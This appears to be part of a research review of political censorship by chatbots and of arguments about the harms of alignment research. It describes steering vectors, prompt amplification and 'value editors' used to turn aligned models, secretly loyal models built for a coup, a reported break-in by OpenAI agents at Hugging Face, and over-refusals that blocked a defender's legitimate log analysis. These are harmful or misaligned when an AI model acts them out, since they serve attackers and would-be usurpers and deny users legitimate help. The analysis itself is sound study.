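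The models were also less selective than the human censors, refusing 42% of the requests in which a citizen opposed the government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify some items, all of which were about organising people in China.

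The American results complicate this account, because those models refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and almost none of the others, even though Beijing doesn't regulate their developers. They may have learned that organising a strike in Wuhan is dangerous for the person who asks. This fits the results fairly well, since organising raised their refusal rate by about 22 percentage points when it was against the government and by only 7 when it was in support. Concern for the user's safety could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but probably not a rate of 86%.

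Repeating the experiment in Chinese changed how the models avoided helping. Deflections, such as a heavily qualified answer or a referral to official channels, rose from 2% of political answers in English to 23% in Chinese. The gap in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, and counting deflections as refusals restored only part of the gap. The classification of the Chinese answers is still preliminary, but an auditor who counts only refusals or tests only in English could easily misjudge how the models behave.

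Studies of other tasks also find that Chinese models avoid political topics. Liu and colleagues cite Pan and Xu (2026), who found that Chinese models refuse sensitive political requests substantially more often than foreign models do, especially on subjects sensitive in China. Ball and Hackemann cite studies including Naseh and colleagues (2025), on DeepSeek-R1, and Qiu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that Chinese chatbots promote the Party's position on Taiwan and refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

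Chinese chatbots can also repeat official rhetoric to users abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three of them with questions in simplified Chinese from accounts located in New York. When a question touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule, the chatbots reproduced official rhetoric word for word.

### Omissions, and changes over time

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for omissions as well as refusals. They used answers from 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures. Each model received the request in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

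To find omissions, another model checked each answer for good and bad deeds, using lists of human rights, development goals and international crimes. For example, if enough models mentioned that Stalin was accused of genocide, an answer that left this out counted as "soft censorship". This method compares models with one another rather than with a historical record, so it misses facts that nearly all of them leave out.

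Noels and colleagues found some censorship, which they define broadly, among models from every region. It was mostly tailored to the provider's home audience, and some models had much higher rates for politicians from their own country. A model usually refused to answer or left information out, but rarely did both. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of openness, because the model may be omitting information from its answers instead.

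A single test also can't show how a model's refusals change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends models the same requests. They collected Wikipedia text on 421 topics, 20 of them heavily censored on the Chinese internet, and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the models. GPT-5 was more permissive than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would be. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI's models, refused the sensitive Chinese topics at a high rate.

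The monitoring also picked up changes OpenAI hadn't announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against anyone who sends abortion pills by post. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the bill caused the change. Dai and colleagues offer such findings as leads for journalists and other researchers.

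### Why did the model refuse?

A model may fail to discuss an event because it lacks information about it, because it learned to avoid the subject from text that a government had already censored, because the developer trained it to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked its answer. Only the last two involve a developer using alignment methods on the finished model, but all four can look the same to a user.

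Censored text from China also affects Western models. Ahmed and Knockel (2024) found that these models avoid topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, but not when asked in traditional characters, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Mainland text in the training data explains this much better than a wish to please Beijing, since a company with that aim would have little reason to treat the two scripts differently. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues found text from state-controlled media in training data and showed that exposure to such text can make a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions the text promotes.

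This is still information control, and the state benefits from it. But the developer may not have intended it, and a company that stopped all its alignment work would still have the problem.

Each type of evidence eliminates some explanations and leaves others open.

| Evidence | Is ignorance a possible explanation? | What it suggests | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, different country (Liu and colleagues) | no | specific sensitivity about China | whether it comes from data, training or a filter |
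| Repeating text supplied by the tester (Dai and colleagues) | no | a restriction, and roughly when it changed | why the provider changed it |
| Form of the refusal (Noels and colleagues) | sometimes | a filter, if the message is an error or a stock reply | whether anyone intended an omission |
| Simplified and traditional characters (Ahmed and Knockel) | unlikely | censored training text | how much later training adds |

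If a model refuses to repeat a Wikipedia passage supplied in the request, the refusal isn't due to ignorance, because the model has the information in front of it. If a model with the same name repeated that passage a month earlier, the pre-training text is also an unlikely cause, since companies don't normally redo pre-training between two tests. A change in later training or in a filter is more plausible.

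The method used by Noels and colleagues provides more evidence about filters than about training. They attribute error messages and identical stock replies to a moderation system outside the model, and refusals in varied wording to the model's training. However, one of their examples of the second type is a model saying that it has no access to data on people, which a model that really knew nothing might also say. They left out the smallest models to reduce this problem. They also state that it is often impossible to assess whether a restriction was intentional, so what they call "censorship" doesn't have to be deliberate.

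Users can sometimes see a filter operating. Ball and Hackemann describe how Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The model had just given the answer, so ignorance can't explain the refusal. People have reported similar behaviour from DeepSeek.

Several sources that support one another suggest that Chinese models in general are deliberately restricted. The law requires such restriction, and the standard specifies tests for it. Financial Times reporting from 2024, which Ball and Hackemann also draw on, describes engineers removing "problematic" material from training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. The models also behave much as one would expect if these measures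 had worked.

Together these make deliberate restriction by far the most likely explanation for a large part of the pattern, but they don't show how much each method contributes to any one model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of censored data from those of safety training that spreads to neighbouring subjects, or from those of developers making their models refuse more than the law requires because a forbidden answer would hurt them more than an unnecessary refusal. If the last explanation is right, the breadth of the refusals reflects the companies' fear of punishment more than precise instructions from the state.

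### Grok

Outside China, the clearest statement of political intent came from Grok's owner, Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects including left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann report that the chatbot's tone shifted quickly afterwards, apparently because of changes to its system prompt.

They also write that someone purposely realigned Grok to promote Musk's political agenda, including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The evidence of intent is weaker here. Grok did bring up the subject in May 2025, but its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If that is accurate, someone with access used the prompt to push a political claim without the company's approval.

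Later that year, an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to give antisemitic answers, praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust death toll. The political shift was deliberate, but nobody seems to have wanted these results, so the praise for Hitler was misalignment.

Intent was much easier to establish in this case because Musk announced it. If he had said nothing, outsiders would have seen the chatbot's politics change and had to guess why, as Dai and colleagues did with abortion pills. A more discreet company could make a similar edit, and researchers would have only the outputs to study.

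### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an order against what it called "woke AI". Dai and colleagues write that under this policy the federal government would contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Ball and Hackemann describe this sort of policy as part of wider pressure on technology companies to make their models fit the president's agenda, for instance by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

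The administration's intention to influence models is therefore public. People disagree about whether this is censorship, partly because they disagree about the instructions the administration wants removed. Those who think the instructions slanted the models will see removing them as a correction, while those who think the instructions protect against discrimination will see a government imposing its own slant and calling it neutral.

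The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, since it concerns what the government buys, whereas the Interim Measures cover every chatbot offered to the public. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably prevent the government from imposing censorship or dictating what models produce, though the First Amendment might to some extent protect a private company that slants its own model. The government may be able to avoid part of that constitutional limit through its purchasing, because a company that finds it expensive to maintain separate versions could change its model for everyone to keep a government contract. Ball and Hackemann make this argument about access to the Chinese market, and the same reasoning would apply to federal contracts.

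It is much less clear whether the order has changed any model. Ball and Hackemann document the pressure but don't measure its effects. OpenAI revised its moderation policy to emphasise "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after the change of president but five months before the order, so the order can't have been the cause. GPT-5, released after the order, refused less than its predecessor overall but then began refusing material on medication abortion. This evidence doesn't tie either change to the White House.

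Other governments have similar ambitions. Ball and Hackemann cite reports by the democracy organisation Freedom House of state intervention, or of attempts to build politically aligned models, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. These reports are evidence of intent. For Russia there are also some measurements, because Noels and colleagues included GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, among the 14 models they studied.

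### Does any of this change what people believe?

Liu, Noels, Dai and their colleagues all measured what models produce but not how it affects readers. The mass manipulation of opinion, which is the damage Ball and Hackemann fear most, therefore remains a prediction.

The concern has some basis. Ball and Hackemann cite a survey of six countries in which the share of people using generative AI every week, mostly to look for information, rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. They also cite research suggesting that modern chatbots are persuasive. But a persuasive chatbot may have little effect on someone who asks it one question about Taiwan and also reads three newspapers. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a slanted or an unslanted version of the same chatbot, let them use it for their own purposes, and compare their beliefs some weeks later.

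The effect probably also depends on what else people can read. The Chinese government already controls the news media and blocks Western chatbots, so a domestic chatbot that repeats the official line may add little to the influence of newspapers and schools. A user in Nairobi or New York can check the chatbot's answer against other sources, but may have less reason to suspect that it needs checking. If a developer has trained the restrictions into a model's weights, they remain in place wherever people download and run it.

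Refusals can still work as censorship even if they can be bypassed. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search that reworded the political requests Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts at each. In preliminary results, it obtained the forbidden help in 74.5% of cases. But Roberts's research on the Chinese internet found that small obstacles deter many people even when determined users can get past them. Most people who ask a chatbot about a petition won't try 64 wordings, and many will probably give up after the first refusal.

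## Can alignment research enable harms worse than censorship?

Most of the documented cases involve chatbots that withhold or slant information. Some researchers fear worse harms, that an attacker might turn a well-behaved model against the values its developers gave it, or that a small group might use obedient AI systems to seize power. Both fears rest more on experiments and argument than on recorded events.

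### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that the better developers align a model, the easier it may become for someone else to misalign it. They note that a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from the model's other knowledge, such as grammar and geography. An attacker may then be able to reverse the distinction without breaking the rest of the model.

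West and Aydin use the verb "misalign" for this, but they mean realigning a model to opposing values on purpose, which is deliberate misuse.

The GPT-2 bug that Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an accidental reversal of this kind. They had told the judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so when the bug reversed the sign of the reward, the model soon wrote nothing else. They explain that the text stayed fluent because of another effect of the same bug. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

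The accident is only weak evidence for the paradox, because the team reversed its own training rather than making a finished, aligned model misaligned. The team also controlled the code, the judges' ratings and the computers. An outsider without that control would need another method.

West and Aydin describe three. An attacker with access to a model's internals can steer it. While the model reads a prompt x, its internal state is a long list of numbers, v(x). Suppose that the prompt is a question about Vladimir Putin. The state just before a pro-Putin answer, written v⁺(x), differs from the state before a neutral answer by roughly the same amount c, whatever the question:

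$$v^{+}(x)\approx v(x)+c$$

Adding the steering vector c pushes a neutral answer towards a pro-Putin one, and subtracting it pushes the answer the other way. If the model separates the two kinds of answer cleanly, c captures the difference between them and little else, so the attacker can change an answer's political slant without making the writing worse.

Users of commercial chatbots can't access the model's internals, but they can write prompts. West and Aydin cite work by Wolf and others showing that if a model retains any tendency to misbehave, a long enough prompt can amplify it. Developers would therefore like to eliminate that tendency. But West and Aydin think that the closer developers get to doing so, the more sharply the model distinguishes good from bad, and the more effectively a prompt can turn it toward the bad.

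The attacker can also leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. A second model, which West and Aydin call a "value editor", changes the values in each answer and keeps everything else. They imagine an autocratic state that can't afford to train its own chatbot, so it runs a website that forwards questions to a foreign chatbot and edits the replies before users see them. The aligned model would help supply training examples for the editor, since developers train it for tasks such as correcting slanted text.

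The article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, and West and Aydin ask other researchers to investigate the idea. A direct test would be to align several copies of one base model to different degrees and measure how much effort it takes to misalign each copy. The experiments below test parts of the argument.

### Does alignment training separate good from bad?

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the party politics of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. Meta had trained it with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses comparisons between responses directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

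In earlier work on the aligned version, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction inside the model that separates Republican from Democratic text. When one tweet from each party is scored along this direction, the Republican one scores higher about 93.5% of the time. For the new study, she gave the base and aligned versions 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences on politics, history, science and everyday matters. The scores covered a range of 1.75 for the base model and 0.40 for the aligned model.

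The answers changed in the same way. The base model completed a sentence about Medicare for All by calling the proposal a disaster for the American people, while the aligned model described it neutrally.

The paradox requires that alignment training sharpened the separation, and this doesn't show whether it did. Tam measured both the base and aligned models along the direction she had found in the aligned model, and she didn't look for a separate direction in the base model. If the two parties were just as easy to tell apart before alignment, the training added nothing for an attacker to exploit.

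Tam's steering experiment tests the next step of the argument, whether the aligned version is easier to steer than the base model. She pushed both versions towards particular kinds of political language and had them complete 12 prompts. With this method, the aligned model was harder to steer. When she pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called the federal government's diversity programmes a joke, while the aligned model kept describing their purpose.

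However, these pushes were fairly weak. At the highest strength, the push towards anti-Biden rhetoric moved the model's internal score by 1.46, whereas a push of the same nominal strength along the whole partisan direction moved it by 12. In the earlier work, pushing the aligned model along the whole direction did reverse its stances. Tam concludes that alignment training "severs" the connection between the model's partisan content and its output, but if a stronger push can still change the output, the training has probably only weakened the connection.

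The attacker therefore doesn't have to teach an aligned Llama any politics, because the model still contains political material. But most of that material presumably came from pre-training, so skipping alignment would leave it in the model with less to suppress it. Tam studied only one small model, and others may differ.

Research on emergent misalignment addresses a similar question about good and bad behaviour in general. Betley and others reported in 2025 that they had trained aligned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The models seemed to respond to what the examples implied about their author's intentions.

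West and Aydin might have expected this. If a model represents its behaviour on a single internal scale from good to bad, shifting its behaviour on one subject could shift it on all of them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for such a scale in an aligned model with 14 billion weights, before any training on bad examples. The model read identical replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, so any difference in its internal state could come only from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

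Nadaf then trained the model on bad examples, after which 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. None were misaligned when he blocked the shared directions throughout training. Adding the directions to the original model, without the bad training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the bad examples, so it may have avoided the broader misalignment partly because it learned less.

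An attacker could use a structure like this. But Nadaf found it in a model that had already been through alignment training, and he leaves open where it came from. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training, and used it to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked for both the aligned version and the version that had only been pre-trained. So at least some of the structure probably comes from pre-training on internet text, which describes many villains, and would be there even if nobody had done any alignment research.

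The size of the effect is also uncertain. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Nadaf trained his own models on the two versions of the code, the insecure version produced between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers and the security-course version between 4.5% and 8.0%, reversing the original order. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate doesn't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability.

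Clean separation can help defenders too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty with a vector taken from the original aligned model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. This partial repair uses the sort of vector that West and Aydin expect attackers to exploit. It wouldn't help against an attacker who runs a private copy of the model, because nobody else can steer that copy.

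### Does it make an attack cheaper?

An aligned model that is easy to turn adds to the danger only if turning it is the attacker's cheapest option:

$$\text{attacker's cost}=\min(\text{cost of turning an aligned model},\ \text{cost of training a harmful one directly})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that direct training costs \$500. A discovery that cuts the cost of making an aligned model harmful from \$5,000 to \$1,000 would then make no difference to the attacker.

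Direct training often takes few resources, because developers publish base models that anyone can download and train on harmful examples, and these models have few trained refusals to overcome. Inducing emergent misalignment also takes few resources, with a few thousand examples being enough, but it produces an erratic model that misbehaves in a fraction of its answers, on subjects its trainer didn't choose. A censor who wants a party line, or a criminal who wants a dependable assistant, would do better to train on the answers they want.

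In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of training on text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only what the text said about AI. One model read ordinary web text, and another read that text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more read the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The invented documents matched the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

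| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories changed the models far more than the bad ones did. The bad stories raised the rate by six percentage points on one set of scenarios and not at all on the other. Tice and colleagues call the harmful effect modest and write that "deliberate misalignment could be achieved through simpler means".

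The comparison is a little more favorable to alignment than it looks. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model was already close to guessing, and 51% isn't a sign of firm bad intentions. Ordinary web text also contains a lot of gloomy writing about AI, so adding a little more may not have had much effect. When the team added the bad stories only near the end of the base model's training, the harmful effect did survive later training.

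When the stories were spread throughout, the model trained on stories about badly behaved AI surprisingly made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model after the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. This supports West and Aydin's premise that a model must learn what is bad to be good, but in this case the knowledge helped the developer.

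Jailbreaks and value editors are more useful to an attacker when the best closed models are much more capable than any that people can download. An attacker who needs the extra capability can't get it by training a weaker model, so one of these tools may be the only way. Even then, the attacker mostly wants the closed model for its capabilities. A state that edits a foreign chatbot's answers benefits from the chatbot's knowledge and fluency, but depends on a provider who can cut off its access at any time.

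The paradox therefore points to a real weakness in aligned models, but little here suggests that alignment research gives attackers much they couldn't get more simply. Someone who controls a developer has even less use for it, because they can train the model to obey them from the start.

### Obedience to a few people

People who seize power by force have always needed soldiers to occupy the ministries, police to control the streets, and officials and engineers to keep the country running afterwards. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A leader whose army consisted largely of AI-controlled weapons would have far fewer human officers to persuade.

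The AI systems in this scenario do what a few people tell them rather than malfunctioning, so successful alignment research could help cause this harm. Someone planning a coup couldn't rely on systems that ignored orders or pursued their own goals, and research that makes AI reliably obedient removes that risk for the planner.

Halting the research wouldn't necessarily stop the planner from trying. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use humans to control the systems. Misaligned systems might keep the power for themselves.

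Davidson and his co-authors distinguish open loyalty from secret loyalty. A head of state could create open loyalty by ordering military systems that obey him personally, and other people would at least have a chance to object. Insiders at an AI company, perhaps the chief executive or a few engineers, could create secret loyalty by training a model that appeared to serve its users and respect the law but acted for the insiders when it mattered. Armed forces and government departments might then adopt the model after it had passed all their tests. If AI systems were by then doing most of the work of building new ones, they could also pass the loyalty on to their successors.

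Some experiments make parts of this plausible. Tam cites work by Hubinger and others in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. In the teacher and student experiment described earlier, a model picked up a trait from text that researchers had cleaned of any visible sign of it. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model in three different ways after training, and the bad disposition survived all of them.

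These were simple traits in fairly small models, though. A useful secret loyalty would have to stay hidden through months of ordinary use, activate only at the right moment, and then guide the model through a long, complicated operation. Its developers would also have to test it without their colleagues noticing. That is much harder than training a chatbot to have a simple trait such as rudeness, and none of these experiments comes close to it.

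One objection to the whole argument is that an aligned system doesn't have to obey whoever gives the orders. Developers could train systems to follow the law, or to respect broad values such as free elections, and to refuse to help anyone seize power. Some developers already have written rules of this kind. Such systems might even be a stronger obstacle than people, because someone plotting to seize power can bribe a general or threaten his family but can't do either to a model.

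But the developer chooses which kind of system to build. Preference training works equally well whether the judges reward respect for the constitution or devotion to the chief executive. Even if the developer sincerely chooses a system that follows the law, that may not be enough, because a government that controls parliament can make its orders legal before it gives them. A system that follows broad values could still refuse such orders, but somebody has to decide what those values are and when they override a lawful order.

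### A state objects to a refusal

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department had been using Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding those two uses.

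Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The government then did much more than end a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

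Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and struck down the designation made under one procurement law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion made under another law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court could therefore rule for the government without rejecting Lin's reasoning.

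The appeals court's reasons bear directly on whether a model may refuse tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as observing that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

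Mondaq adds that the majority didn't think it mattered whether Anthropic could reach the model after delivery, because the training alone could constrain military operations. So a refusal trained into the weights can count as a security risk in itself, even if the developer is open about it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

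Nothing in these accounts suggests that the department was planning to seize power, and it asked only for lawful uses. It also had a reasonable objection, since anyone who worries about small groups controlling powerful AI should be uneasy about a company's executives deciding what an elected government's armed forces may do. But mass surveillance and weapons that need no human operator are also among the things a coup planner would most want, so it matters a great deal who can switch those refusals off.

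The government didn't force Anthropic to retrain Claude, and the company kept its two limits. The September ruling also leaves other federal agencies free to use Anthropic's products. Still, one model's refusal gives little protection if another company will supply a model that doesn't refuse. Exclusion from military work is also an expensive penalty, and other developers will have noticed it. Ball and Hackemann expected states to influence models by passing laws that bind the companies, but in this case the government relied on its power as a customer.

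The dispute isn't over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

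## What is the case for stopping alignment research?

Few published works call for a complete halt to alignment research. Many of the arguments for one come from people who want something milder, or who, like Ball and Hackemann, describe them in order to disagree. Outright opposition is easier to find on the forum LessWrong, in posts such as *The case against AI alignment* and *The case for stopping AI safety research*. The philosopher Yum (2024) argues in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* that progress on alignment probably makes people less safe.

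Some critics object that alignment takes choices away from users, others that it speeds up AI development, and others that it makes dangerous systems look safe enough to build.

### Freedom to ask

Ball and Hackemann sketch a libertarian argument that they don't endorse. An adult who asks a chatbot for something has already decided they want it, and it isn't obvious that a developer should overrule them. People can write radical pamphlets or dangerous instructions in Microsoft Word, and nobody requires Microsoft to check every document.

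In the same argument, the step from a complaint about refusals to a case for stopping research is the claim that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance". People in repressive countries use virtual private networks to get round internet censorship, and a working jailbreak similarly lets users get round a chatbot's restrictions. If that is right, the flaws in today's safeguards protect users, and researchers who fix those flaws remove that protection, whatever their reasons.

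The comparison with Word works well for opinions but poorly for instructions. Anyone who types a recipe for a nerve agent into Word must already have it, whereas a chatbot might supply the steps the user was missing, and the victims would have had no say. But when someone wants a violent short story or an account of a massacre, the reader is more or less the only person taking a risk, so the libertarian has a point.

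Jailbreaks are also unreliable insurance. They can't recover knowledge that a developer filtered out before training, and many people will give up after the first refusal. Once a jailbreak becomes widely known, the developer can fix it. Until then, criminals can use it too, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge.

*AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay by Wang and Göksel from early in Donald Trump's second term, makes a stronger case. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by a state or corporation. By that definition, a chatbot's refusal to give bomb recipes is censorship, which they accept because they don't think censorship is always wrong. They object to the word "alignment" because it makes a political decision sound purely positive. In their view, researchers worry about models or users becoming too powerful, but rarely about the companies that make the models or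 the governments that pressure those companies. They blame this partly on funding, since most of it comes from industry, governments and technology billionaires.

One of their examples comes from the months before the 2024 US presidential election, when OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general questions about voting, including registration, postal ballots and polling places. The company may have wanted to avoid giving out wrong information, but it was withholding facts that every voter is entitled to know.

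Wang and Göksel expect over-blocking to get worse because chatbot companies may be liable for what their models write, which gives them a reason to refuse anything doubtful. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 makes it difficult to hold a platform liable for what its users post. But chatbot companies argue in copyright disputes that they produce content rather than host it, so the law may not protect them. Wang and Göksel point out that people freely share lock-picking diagrams on Instagram while ChatGPT refuses to explain the subject. Restrictions may also accumulate because companies train new models partly on text from older ones.

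They also imagined ChatGPT refusing an American's urgent request for help with abortion care. Dai and colleagues later found that GPT-5 had begun refusing to provide material on medication abortion, though they couldn't establish why.

The claim that *all* alignment is censorship goes too far. Wang and Göksel themselves write that post-training is necessary to make a model's output meaningful. A raw text predictor may respond to a question with five more questions, and training it to answer gives users more information. They also don't want alignment research to stop. They ask for standard transparency reports, a way to appeal restrictions, laws that don't push companies to over-block, and funding for research on measuring and circumventing censorship.

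*Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) makes a legal case for freedom. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients in disputes with internet regulators around the world, was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down together. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and regulating companies that won't cooperate. Byrne objects that writing software is generally protected expression in the United States, unless the author intends to commit or assist a crime. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Byrne replies that the Constitution protects speech and not accounting fraud.

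He also expects the evaluators to behave like censors. His example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising initiative that disbanded in 2024. According to the House Judiciary Committee, it worked with regulators around the world to pressure Twitter over its moderation decisions. The warning is fair, but the parallel is loose, because the alliance dealt with what people posted, while Amodei's evaluators would check safety practices and training. An evaluator with that much access might even notice that someone has ordered a model to hide something.

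Byrne opposes compulsion but does not object to a company slowing its own work. His reasoning also counts against a legal ban on alignment research. If the state shouldn't tell companies what software to write, it shouldn't forbid them to write software that refuses requests. A believer in free speech could still ask researchers to stop voluntarily.

### Refusing the wrong person

Safeguards also block requests made for good reasons, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to reports, American models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the refusals but doesn't name the models, so it doesn't confirm that they were American.

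The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and wanted to use language models to work out what had happened. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, which triggered the commercial models' guardrails, so the team ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

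CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes the models that declined as leading US models, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. GLM-5.2 comes from the Beijing company Zhipu AI.

Hugging Face could work around the refusal because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself, which a small firm under attack might lack. Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advised other defenders to have their own model ready before they need it.

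One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but mistaken refusals are hard to avoid when few requests are malicious. Suppose attackers send 100 of every 100,000 questions about hacking, and a classifier blocks 95% of the attackers' questions and 2% of everyone else's. It blocks 95 malicious questions and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the questions it blocks are legitimate.

People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face case. Clement Delangue, the company's co-founder, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, thought AI companies should keep their safeguards but control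 who gets which capabilities. OpenAI did something like this when it admitted Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme.

More accurate classifiers might not have helped much, because an attack log contains the same text whoever submits it. CNA notes that attackers have fooled models by posing as defenders. To tell the two apart, a provider has to know who is asking, which it can learn only by checking its customers. Checks would have helped Hugging Face, but the provider would still decide who counts as trustworthy, which is close to the libertarians' original objection.

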